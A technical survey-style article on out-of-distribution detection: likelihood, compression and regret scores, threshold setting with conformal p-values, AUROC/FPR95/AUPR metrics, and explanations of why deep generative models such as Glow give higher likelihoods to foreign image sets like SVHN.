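# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by likelihood and complexity scores, and the standard baselines

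## Giving each unlabelled input a score and deciding with a threshold

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a single input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. An input from the same source is in-distribution (ID), and one from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters because a classifier returns an answer for any input. For example, a skin-lesion classifier will assign a lesion type to a photograph of healthy skin, and nothing in the form of the answer shows that it is worthless. A detector allows the system to withhold that answer or pass the photograph to a doctor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017, although statisticians have looked for outliers for far longer.

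The training data come from one source, and the test inputs have no class labels or indication of their origin. For each input $x$, the detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $S(x) > \tau$, the detector flags the input and the system abstains; otherwise the system accepts the input and uses the model's prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the rule, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence that an input is OOD. Many papers instead use a confidence score, which is high for ID inputs, so readers have to flip its sign before comparing it with an OOD score.

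Scores come mainly from two kinds of model. A density model is a generative model that assigns a likelihood to any input, and it needs no class labels, even in training. A classifier needs labels in training but not at test time. The standard baseline score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the probability the classifier gives its most likely class, negated so that a high score indicates an OOD input.

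Defining OOD inputs as those from a different source includes both semantic shift, which brings new kinds of object, and covariate shift, which brings familiar kinds that look different. For a classifier of cats and dogs, an aeroplane is an example of semantic shift and a cartoon cat is an example of covariate shift. The classifier has no correct class for the aeroplane, but it can still label the cartoon cat correctly, and its designers usually want it to. Most work on classifiers therefore counts only new classes as OOD. Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial, but they accept it for uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may prefer to reject anything unlike the training data. The same input can therefore be ID in one study and OOD in another. Cai and colleagues give the example of a graph from a known class but a new domain, which is ID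 if the target is new classes and OOD if the target is new sources.

Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty, from near-OOD data that closely resemble the training data to far-OOD data that plainly do not, though the line between them is a matter of judgement. Some error is unavoidable because whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from. If two sources can both produce a certain image, no function of the image alone can determine which of them did.

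### Neighbouring tasks

Predicting a classifier's errors looks like the same problem and is a different one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP for both tasks but tested them separately. Their classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, got 20.7% of the test images wrong. Every one of those images is ID, so a perfect OOD detector would have let all the errors through. The mismatch runs the other way too. As *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out, a classifier may label an OOD input correctly, and a good OOD detector will then throw away a good prediction. (With new classes this second case cannot arise.)

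Uncertainty about which known label is right can also be confused with uncertainty about whether the input is ID at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. If a blurred image shows an animal that might be a cat or a dog, the label is very uncertain, but there may be no doubt that the input is ID. An aeroplane can leave little uncertainty about the label and a lot about whether it is ID, if it happens to share whatever features the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

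Detecting that a whole batch has shifted is a third task. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares a set of incoming inputs with a set of training inputs using two-sample tests, which check whether two samples come from the same distribution. One of its artificial shifts removed a fraction of the images of a single class. This changed the batch's distribution, but every remaining image came from the original source, so there were no OOD inputs to detect. Conversely, one foreign image among ten thousand will hardly change a batch statistic. The paper states that its framework cannot decide whether any given sample is ID or OOD.

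Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are even closer to OOD detection, and their definitions vary. Yang and colleagues define anomaly detection as treating all ID data as one normal class, whereas Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it by its training data, which may contain some anomalies. An anomaly also differs from an OOD input in that it may be a rare example from the usual source. Such an input is ID, however odd it looks, so an OOD detector that flags it has made a mistake.

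### Three quantities that go by the name of complexity

Several OOD scores rest on "complexity", and the word stands for at least three different quantities.

One score is the length of the input's code under a trained density model. If a model gives an input probability $p$, a suitable coding scheme can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an input with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The negative log-likelihood is therefore a code length, up to discretisation, since a density over continuous values gives a probability only once we fix how finely to round them. Dividing by the number of values in the input gives bits per dimension. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so at 3 bits per dimension its code takes 9,216 bits, compared with 24,576 for the raw image at 8 bits per value. The code length depends on the training data, so the same photograph of a face has different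 code lengths under a model of faces and a model of house numbers.

The length of an input after lossless compression by a general program, such as PNG, doesn't depend on a training set. A plain grey square shrinks to almost nothing, and random noise hardly shrinks at all. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses this length, in bits per dimension, as a practical upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the input, and no algorithm can compute it in general. Below, "input complexity" always means the compressed length. Serrà and colleagues subtract it from the model's code length to get a complexity-corrected score.

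The remaining quantity is how much the model would have to change to fit the input. *Deep pNML* (2019) and *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) add the test input to the training data, refit, and measure the regret, which is how much better a refitted model would predict this input than the model in use. They treat high regret as evidence that the input is OOD. Regret can be zero for an input unlike anything in the training data if it lies far from the boundary between classes, where one extra example would barely alter the prediction. Neither of the two code lengths behaves this way, so a finding about one of the three quantities does not carry over to the others.

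In most of machine learning, "model complexity" refers to the size or flexibility of a model. It is not a standard name for any one OOD scoring method, so readers who see it used for OOD detection have to check which quantity the writer computed.

### Choosing the threshold

A score alone decides nothing. Serrà and colleagues list four ways to put one to use, and each asks for something different.

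The least demanding way to use the scores is to rank a batch of new inputs and have a person examine the top $k$. This requires no threshold or reference data, but it cannot classify an input that arrives alone.

A fixed cut-off needs a score with a meaningful zero. The complexity-corrected score has one because it compares two explanations of the input, the trained model and the general compressor. If both are equally probable beforehand, a score above 0 means that the compressor explains the input better, and the rule flags it. The cut-off needs no tuning, but the results depend on the compressor. A better compressor gives shorter lengths, which raises every score and leads the rule to flag more inputs.

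The third way is to take a quantile of the scores of ID data. To wrongly flag about 5% of ID inputs, one sets $\tau$ so that 5% of known ID inputs score above it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn this into an exact procedure. Hold back $n$ ID inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from training, score them, and for a new input compute (with signs turned so that high scores mean OOD)

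$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If $x$ is ID, the probability that $p(x) \le \alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, for any score and any data. With 99 held-back inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule flags $x$ when at most four of their scores are at least $S(x)$.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets one might have held back, so the false-alarm rate for any single set may be higher. With 99 held-back inputs and continuous scores, the detector's true false-alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points; with 9,999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues therefore also give a stricter guarantee that holds with a chosen confidence for the particular set used. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses bisection to find a cut-off with this kind of guarantee, in one example keeping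 false alarms to at most 5% with 90% confidence.

The threshold must be set on data that the model was not trained on. Serrà and colleagues trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10 photographs, then scored both the training images and unseen CIFAR-10 test images. Under the complexity-corrected score, a random test image scored higher than a random training image 61.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A threshold set on the training images would therefore have produced more false alarms than planned.

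The miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, can't be estimated from ID data, because it depends on how OOD inputs score and ID data carry no information about that. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports how much the miss rate can vary between OOD datasets. One detector tested was ODIN, a refinement of MSP from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), on a network trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set at 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), 11.4% from LSUN (scenes) and 50.9% from SVHN (house numbers). A second detector, with its threshold set by the same rule, missed 14.1% of Tiny ImageNet and about 5% of each of the other two.

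The fourth way is to tune the threshold on known OOD data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried this, setting ODIN's threshold on CIFAR-100 at the point where false alarms and misses were equally frequent. Misses on the other three sets fell to 0.5%, 1.9% and 17.0%, but false alarms rose to 19.6%. Tuning lets the designer choose both error rates for the OOD data at hand, but it doesn't guarantee a miss rate for other kinds of OOD data, and the kind that will appear in deployment is usually unknown.

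### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

The right threshold depends on the application, so most papers report a metric that doesn't require choosing one. This is usually the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting as one half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

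Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.5. There are six pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD input scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.4, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but reversed, with OOD inputs tending to score lower than ID ones. The AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. In the experiment above, ODIN's AUROC on SVHN was 0.899, which many readers would call good, but at a 5% false alarm rate it still missed half of the house numbers.

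FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) here means the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. This definition comes from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* and treats ID as the positive class. The miss rates of 4.3%, 11.4% and 50.9% are FPR95 values. In the small case, accepting at least 95% of the three ID inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.4. The OOD input with a score of 0.3 is then wrongly accepted, and FPR95 is 1/2.

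FPR95 also has a second definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as the positive class and defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, catching both OOD inputs means flagging every input that scores 0.3 or higher. This includes one of the three ID inputs, so FPR95 is 1/3. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both definitions in prominent papers, and found some papers that never state which class is positive. FPR95 figures from different papers can be compared only if they use the same definition. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is negated.

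AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. Papers report AUPR with either class as positive, often as "AUPR-out" and "AUPR-in", and the two can differ a lot.

Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are. Going down the five scores from the highest, precision is 1 at the first OOD input and 2/3 at the second. Averaging these two values, a common way to compute the area, gives an AUPR of 5/6. Replacing each ID input with ten that have the same score leaves the AUROC at 5/6, because the share of correctly ordered pairs stays the same. But the second OOD input now ranks below ten ID inputs, so precision there drops to 2/12 and the AUPR falls to 7/12. Random guessing always gives an AUROC of about 0.5, but its AUPR is about the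 share of the positive class in the test set, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

### When OOD inputs are rare

A user who receives a flag mostly wants to know whether it is right. The probability that it is depends on the base rate, the share of OOD inputs among all inputs. Suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD, and the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 9,900 are ID, so the detector flags 95 OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs. Of these 590 flags, 95 are right, or about 16%.

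In a benchmark where half of the test inputs are OOD, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one OOD input for every five ID inputs, and at that ratio 79% would be right. If only 1 in 100 inputs is OOD, getting even half of the flags right while still catching 95% of OOD inputs requires a false-alarm rate below 1%. Few published tests provide much information about thresholds that strict.

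Bates and colleagues show how to control the share of wrong flags directly when the inputs come in a batch. Their procedure computes $p(x)$ for each of $m$ inputs, sorts the values in increasing order, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest values. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flags is wrong. The procedure needs a lot of held-back ID data. To flag 100 inputs out of 10,000 with $\alpha = 0.05$, it needs values of $p$ no greater than 0.0005, and since $p$ can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, that takes at least 1,999 held-back inputs. It also doesn't help catch OOD inputs that score like ID ones.

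### The datasets

Tests of these scores usually take one public image collection as ID and another as OOD, so that the origin of every image is known. How OOD an image is, and in what way, depends on the pair. For a model of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers are mostly a covariate shift; for a model of animals and vehicles they are a semantic shift, and the images look different besides. Some pairs also make detection easier or harder for reasons that have little to do with the task. Six collections recur throughout the literature:

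- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, on a plain background.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale images of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes, in the same size and number as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-100: as many photographs in the same format in 100 other classes, some of them close to those of CIFAR-10 (a "pickup truck" class beside CIFAR-10's "truck").
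- SVHN: more than 600,000 colour images of digits from photographed house numbers, 32 × 32 pixels.
- CelebA: about 200,000 photographs of the faces of celebrities, which experimenters usually shrink to the size of the other sets.

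## Likelihood as a score, and why it can prefer foreign images

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed training a density model on the same inputs as a neural network and refusing to predict for any input whose density is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that the network probably saw too few examples in low-density regions to decide reliably there. The corresponding OOD score is the negative log-likelihood, $S(x) = -\log p(x)$. It needs no OOD examples, but it fails on some pairs of image collections that people easily tell apart.

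### How density models compute a likelihood

A normalising flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ so that the latent vectors of the training images look like draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_x(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

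The latent term, $\log p_z(f(x))$, is the log-density of the latent vector under the Gaussian. The other term corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The Jacobian, $\partial f/\partial x$, is the matrix of derivatives of every latent value with respect to every pixel value, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ expands a tiny volume around $x$. If $f$ maps a small region of images onto a larger region of latent space, the small region has the same total probability as the larger one, so its density is higher. In one dimension, $f(x) = 4x$ gives $x$ a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1/4. Its peak is four times as high as that of the standard Gaussian, which adds $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to the log-density.

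Computing the determinant of a general 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for each image would be slow. Glow, and the older flow RealNVP, avoid this with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, leaves $a$ as it is and replaces $b$ with

$$b' = (b + t(a)) \odot e^{s(a)},$$

where a neural network computes the shift $t(a)$ and the scale $s(a)$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer's log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s(a)$. Inverting the layer is easy too, because $a$ is still there to recompute the shift and the scale.

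Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict the pixel values one at a time, each from those before it, and add up the log-probabilities, which requires no determinant: $\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a shorter latent code. Its likelihood is an integral over all possible codes, and researchers have to approximate it, whereas flows and autoregressive models give exact values. A flow's value is a density, while a stored image has pixel values limited to 256 levels. If a little random noise is added to each pixel value first, the log-density averaged over the noise is a lower bound on the log-probability of the stored image.

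### The reversal

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured average code lengths of 3.386 bits per dimension on the training images, 3.464 on unseen CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN house numbers. Over the 3,072 values of an image, SVHN images take on average about 3,300 fewer bits than CIFAR-10 test images, which corresponds to a density about $10^{994}$ times higher. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST gave 2.958 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST test images and 1.833 on MNIST digits, a difference of about 880 bits over 784 values.

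The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the one for CIFAR-10, so the gap is not due to a few unusual images. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. RealNVP, a PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same gap. A Glow trained on CelebA faces gave SVHN higher likelihoods than faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, gave SVHN much higher likelihoods than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 slightly higher ones. The CIFAR-10 Glow gave its highest likelihood to a uniform grey image, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Random noise scored 15.773 bits per dimension, far more than the 8 bits per value of the raw image, so the score does detect some OOD inputs.

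The failure runs in one direction only. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as Bishop's rule requires. An identity helps to show why. *Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that splits a dataset's average log-likelihood into an entropy and a divergence. For images from a source $q$ and a model $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

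The entropy $H(q)$ is the average code length under a perfect model of $q$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the extra length from using $p$ instead. An OOD dataset therefore gets a longer average code than in-distribution data only if this extra length exceeds any reduction from its lower entropy.

Figures from Nalisnick and colleagues give rough estimates of the model mismatch and the entropy difference. SVHN images take 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10, so the mismatch adds 0.332 bits. But when each dataset has its own model, SVHN takes 1.407 fewer bits than CIFAR-10 (3.464 minus 2.057). The CIFAR-10 model therefore needs 1.075 fewer bits for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 (1.407 minus 0.332). For MNIST, the mismatch adds 0.571 bits and the entropy difference is 1.696. The SVHN-trained Glow is imperfect,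 so the true mismatch and entropy difference for SVHN are both somewhat higher, by the same amount. In the opposite direction, CIFAR-10 images have the higher entropy and the mismatch adds more bits, so an SVHN model correctly gives them a lower likelihood than SVHN images.

Later work repeated the comparison with other models and reported AUROCs, which fall below 0.5 when the reversal occurs. In the table, the Glow figures and the PixelCNN++ figures that don't involve CelebA come from *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* by Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), who trained each model first on a broad collection of small photographs and then on the ID data. The other PixelCNN++ figures, and those for a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixel values, come from *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative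 Models* by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020). The last column, from *The Signal in the Noise* by Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), shows that newer flows behave in much the same way. They used flow matching, a recent way to train flows that turn noise into images by a continuous movement rather than a stack of layers.

| ID | OOD | Glow | PixelCNN++ | Gaussian | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
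| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.02 | 0.105 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.979 | – | 0.980 |
| CelebA | SVHN | – | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.179 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.728 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | – | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.496 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.517 | – | – |

Most of the 0.98 AUROC for models trained on SVHN would arise even if the choice of training set had no effect on how a model ranks images. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model and an SVHN model ranked all images in the same order. Their AUROCs would add up to 1, because any pair in the right order under one model would be in the wrong order under the other. Two perfect detectors would give a sum of 2. The sums are 1.07 for Glow, 1.11 for PixelCNN++ and 1.09 for flow matching, so training on one dataset rather than the other changes the ranking very little.

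### Data variance and model curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the change-of-variables formula to find the cause. Under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images had slightly lower latent densities than CIFAR-10 images, as they should, but much larger log-determinants. To test whether the log-determinant caused the higher likelihoods, they trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, so the determinant is the same for every image. SVHN images still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images under this model.

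They then derived an approximate condition for the reversal. Let $p^*$ be the training source, $q$ another source and $p$ the model. Expanding $\log p$ to second order around a point $x_0$ and averaging over both sources gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \nabla \log p(x_0)^{\top}\big(\mathbb{E}_q[x] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

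where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the pixel values. If both sources have the same mean image and $x_0$ is that mean, the gradient term vanishes. What remains is the curvature of the log-density, multiplied by the difference in covariance. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so a source with less variance than the training data gets a higher average likelihood.

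For the constant-volume Glow with a Gaussian latent distribution of variance $\sigma^2$, the expression reduces to

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c} \alpha_c^2\,(V_{q,c} - V_{p^*,c}),$$

where $V_{q,c}$ and $V_{p^*,c}$ are the pixel variances of colour channel $c$ summed over the image, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the network's weights. The sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN has the smaller value in every channel, and $\alpha_c^2$ can't be negative, so the formula predicts the reversal whatever the weights are. This would explain why neither longer training nor averaging several models removed it. The formula also predicts that shrinking the variance of an image should raise its likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images did go up.

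The derivation relies on strong assumptions. A second-order expansion is accurate only close to $x_0$, and real images lie far from the mean image. The means of the two datasets differ by up to 38 of the 256 pixel levels. The formula applies only to constant-volume flows, and it treats pixel values as uncorrelated, although they are strongly correlated in photographs.

The account becomes more convincing if we drop the assumption that pixels are uncorrelated. Take a Gaussian model, for which the second-order expression is exact, and two neighbouring pixels whose values have mean 0, variance 1 and, in the training data, correlation 0.9. The sum of the two values then varies a lot and their difference varies little, so the model assigns a low likelihood to pairs with an unusually large difference. Now take smoother OOD images with the same means and variances but a correlation of 0.99. The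 OOD pair has a log-likelihood 0.6 bits higher on average, whereas the formula for uncorrelated pixels predicts no gap. A model trained on the smooth images gives the rougher ones a log-likelihood 6.5 bits lower on average than it gives the smooth ones. Added up over the hundreds of pixel pairs in an image, these gaps produce the reversal and explain why it occurs in only one direction.

The Gaussian column of the table tests this on real images. The Gaussian represents only means, variances and correlations, yet its AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 0.02, even further below 0.5 than the deep models' AUROCs. The reversal therefore doesn't require a neural network.

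### Local pixel statistics

Deep models can represent far more than correlations, so it is still odd that they behave so similarly. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the behaviour to what coupling layers learn. A larger scale $s(a)$ raises the log-determinant, but it also magnifies $b + t(a)$, which lowers the latent density unless $b + t(a)$ is close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when the layer can predict $b$ from $a$. In RealNVP, many layers split the image like a chessboard, with $a$ on the black squares and $b$ on the white, so each pixel in $b$ has neighbours in $a$. In almost any picture, the colours of these neighbours predict the pixel well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that layers trained only on images of clothing predicted $b$ just as well in images of handwritten digits.

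They next changed the split so that $a$ was the top half of the image and $b$ the bottom half, or the reverse, so copying from neighbouring pixels no longer worked. The first layer now predicted badly, but the later ones reconstructed their half almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not predict the top of a digit from its bottom. The later layers succeeded because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the values it produced for the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. The flow had therefore learned a second general-purpose method that works on foreign images.

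Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues made both tricks harder by forcing the network inside each coupling layer to pass its information through a narrow bottleneck. A flow trained on FashionMNIST then assigned lower likelihoods to MNIST digits than to clothing images. For a flow trained on CelebA, the same change narrowed the gap, but SVHN images still received slightly higher likelihoods. Flows have the capacity to separate the datasets, but ordinary training doesn't require them to. When the researchers trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it learned to do so.

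Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how much of the likelihood comes from local detail. They compared each pixel with the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and used a histogram of the differences to compute a crude pseudo-likelihood for each image. Its ranking of images had a correlation above 0.83 with the ranking by Glow's likelihood. For small Glows trained on patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which never contained a whole object, the correlation was above 0.95. Full Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a broad collection of photographs produced rankings with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models, which is consistent with the AUROC sums just above 1.

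They also mixed pairs of images using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes of the waves carry most of the texture, and their phases carry most of the shapes. An image with the amplitudes of one photograph and the phases of another looks like the second photograph. But its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the first and below 0.05 with that of the second.

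A comparison by Bomatter and colleagues changes the texture and leaves the objects alone. They scored the test images of CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, using a flow trained on the undamaged images. The likelihood caught several kinds of added noise perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.00. For Gaussian blur and zoom blur the AUROC was 0.20, and for reduced contrast 0.19, so the damaged photographs usually had higher likelihoods than the originals. The objects were the same throughout. What changed was how well a pixel's neighbours predict it, and the likelihood moved in the direction that local statistics would suggest. (House numbers are also easy to compress, which is how Serrà and colleagues explain the reversal; smooth images give short files for much the same reason that they give high likelihoods.)

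The network's design also matters. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a Glow, which cover small neighbourhoods, with layers that connect every pixel to every other. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the new network was a much worse density model, using 4.8 bits per dimension on in-distribution data instead of 2.9. Convolutions can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues' Gaussian has none and also fails.

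If local detail makes the score unreliable, removing it from the input should help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on embeddings, vectors of 1,792 features that a network trained on ImageNet extracts from each image. Flows trained on the embeddings of SVHN or CelebA separated that dataset from the others almost perfectly. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the AUROC was 0.73, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The ImageNet network had already learned which features distinguish objects, so this doesn't fix likelihood on its own. But it shows that the same kind of model, trained the same way, can give a useful score once the input describes objects.

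### High density outside the typical set

The explanations so far attribute the reversal to what models learn. Another is that we should expect it from high-dimensional distributions in general, because the points with the highest density are not the points that the distribution produces.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Of all sequences of 1,000 tosses, 1,000 heads is the most probable, at about $2^{-152}$. Any one sequence with 100 tails has a probability of only about $2^{-469}$, but there are so many of them that practically every run of the coin gives roughly 100 tails, and nobody ever sees 1,000 heads. The sequences that do occur form the typical set. Formally, it contains the sequences $x_1, \dots, x_N$ whose average code length is within $\epsilon$ of the entropy $H$:

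$$H - \epsilon \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \;\le\; H + \epsilon.$$

For long enough sequences of independent draws, the set holds nearly all of the probability, however small $\epsilon$ is.

The standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is the usual example for images. Its density is highest at the centre, but its draws lie near a shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$, because almost none of the volume is near the centre. With 3,072 dimensions, the radius is about 55.4, and a draw's distance from the centre varies by only about 0.7. The log-density at the centre is $d/2 = 1{,}536$ nats higher than on the shell, or about 2,200 bits, which is comparable to the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) centres such a Gaussian on a uniform grey image. Samples from it never look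 uniformly grey, even though that image has the highest density.

They conjecture that SVHN images are in a similar position under a model of CIFAR-10, with high density but outside the typical set. As support, they note that the CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a high likelihood but never generates images that look like them, and that the FashionMNIST model never generates the all-black image to which it gives its highest density. Wang and colleagues add that a well-understood model, a Gaussian fitted to pixel values, fails in the same way. They also built a different test from the models whose likelihoods had failed as scores, and this test detected most of the OOD sets. They conclude that the reversal is not clear evidence of a bad model.

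The analogy with the Gaussian has limits. Wang and colleagues know of concentration results only for special families of distributions, which do not include photographs in general. CIFAR-10 has a wide range of likelihoods. In the experiment by Bomatter and colleagues, the images with the highest and the lowest likelihoods both came from CIFAR-10 and not from SVHN, so a high likelihood alone does not show that an image is outside the ID data. A typicality test, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, wrongly flags these images. Dimension alone also does not easily explain why likelihood does poorly on images, because it works much better on the embeddings, which still have 1,792 dimensions.

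### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, raise a more basic objection to the typical-set explanation. If house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, the two sources must overlap, so the process behind CIFAR-10 could in principle produce a house number. No detector could then be perfect, even with exact knowledge of the ID distribution. A wrong model could also detect OOD images better than the true one, because a model with density proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the ID density and $q$ the OOD density, would rank images optimally for telling the two sources apart, while the true density $p$ generally would not.

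A defender of the typical-set view can accept both consequences, since that view already implies that a perfect density may be a poor score. The argument depends mainly on whether the sources overlap at all. Zhang and colleagues think they do not, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero, and the mismatch term in the earlier identity would be infinite instead of a third of a bit per dimension. Likelihood would separate the datasets perfectly, so on this view the reversal is an error in the model.

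They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice of region. For the Gaussian, a ball of radius 58 contains practically all the probability, and still does if its centre is removed. The ID data give no reason to remove the centre rather than some other region of negligible probability.

An error of this kind can have almost no effect on held-out likelihood. If a model of CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a total probability of one in a million, the average code for a photograph would be about 0.0000014 bits longer, a difference too small for a held-out test to detect. A million samples from the model would contain about one house number. The density at the house numbers could still be enormous, because density is probability divided by volume and the region might be tiny. Zhang and colleagues report that a model with good samples and a good held-out likelihood can fail at OOD detection.

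Kirichenko and colleagues prove a stronger result about the training data. For any bounded density, any finite set of OOD images and any $c$, another density has the same value at every training image and a value of at least $c$ at every OOD image. The construction keeps the original density in tiny balls around the training images, which together hold at most half of the probability. It moves the rest into balls around the OOD images, with a total volume of $1/(2c)$. Training by maximum likelihood can't distinguish the two densities, so which one is learned depends on the design of the network. Held-out ID images would expose this construction, since its density is zero at any that fall outside the balls, but they would not expose the one-in-a-million error.

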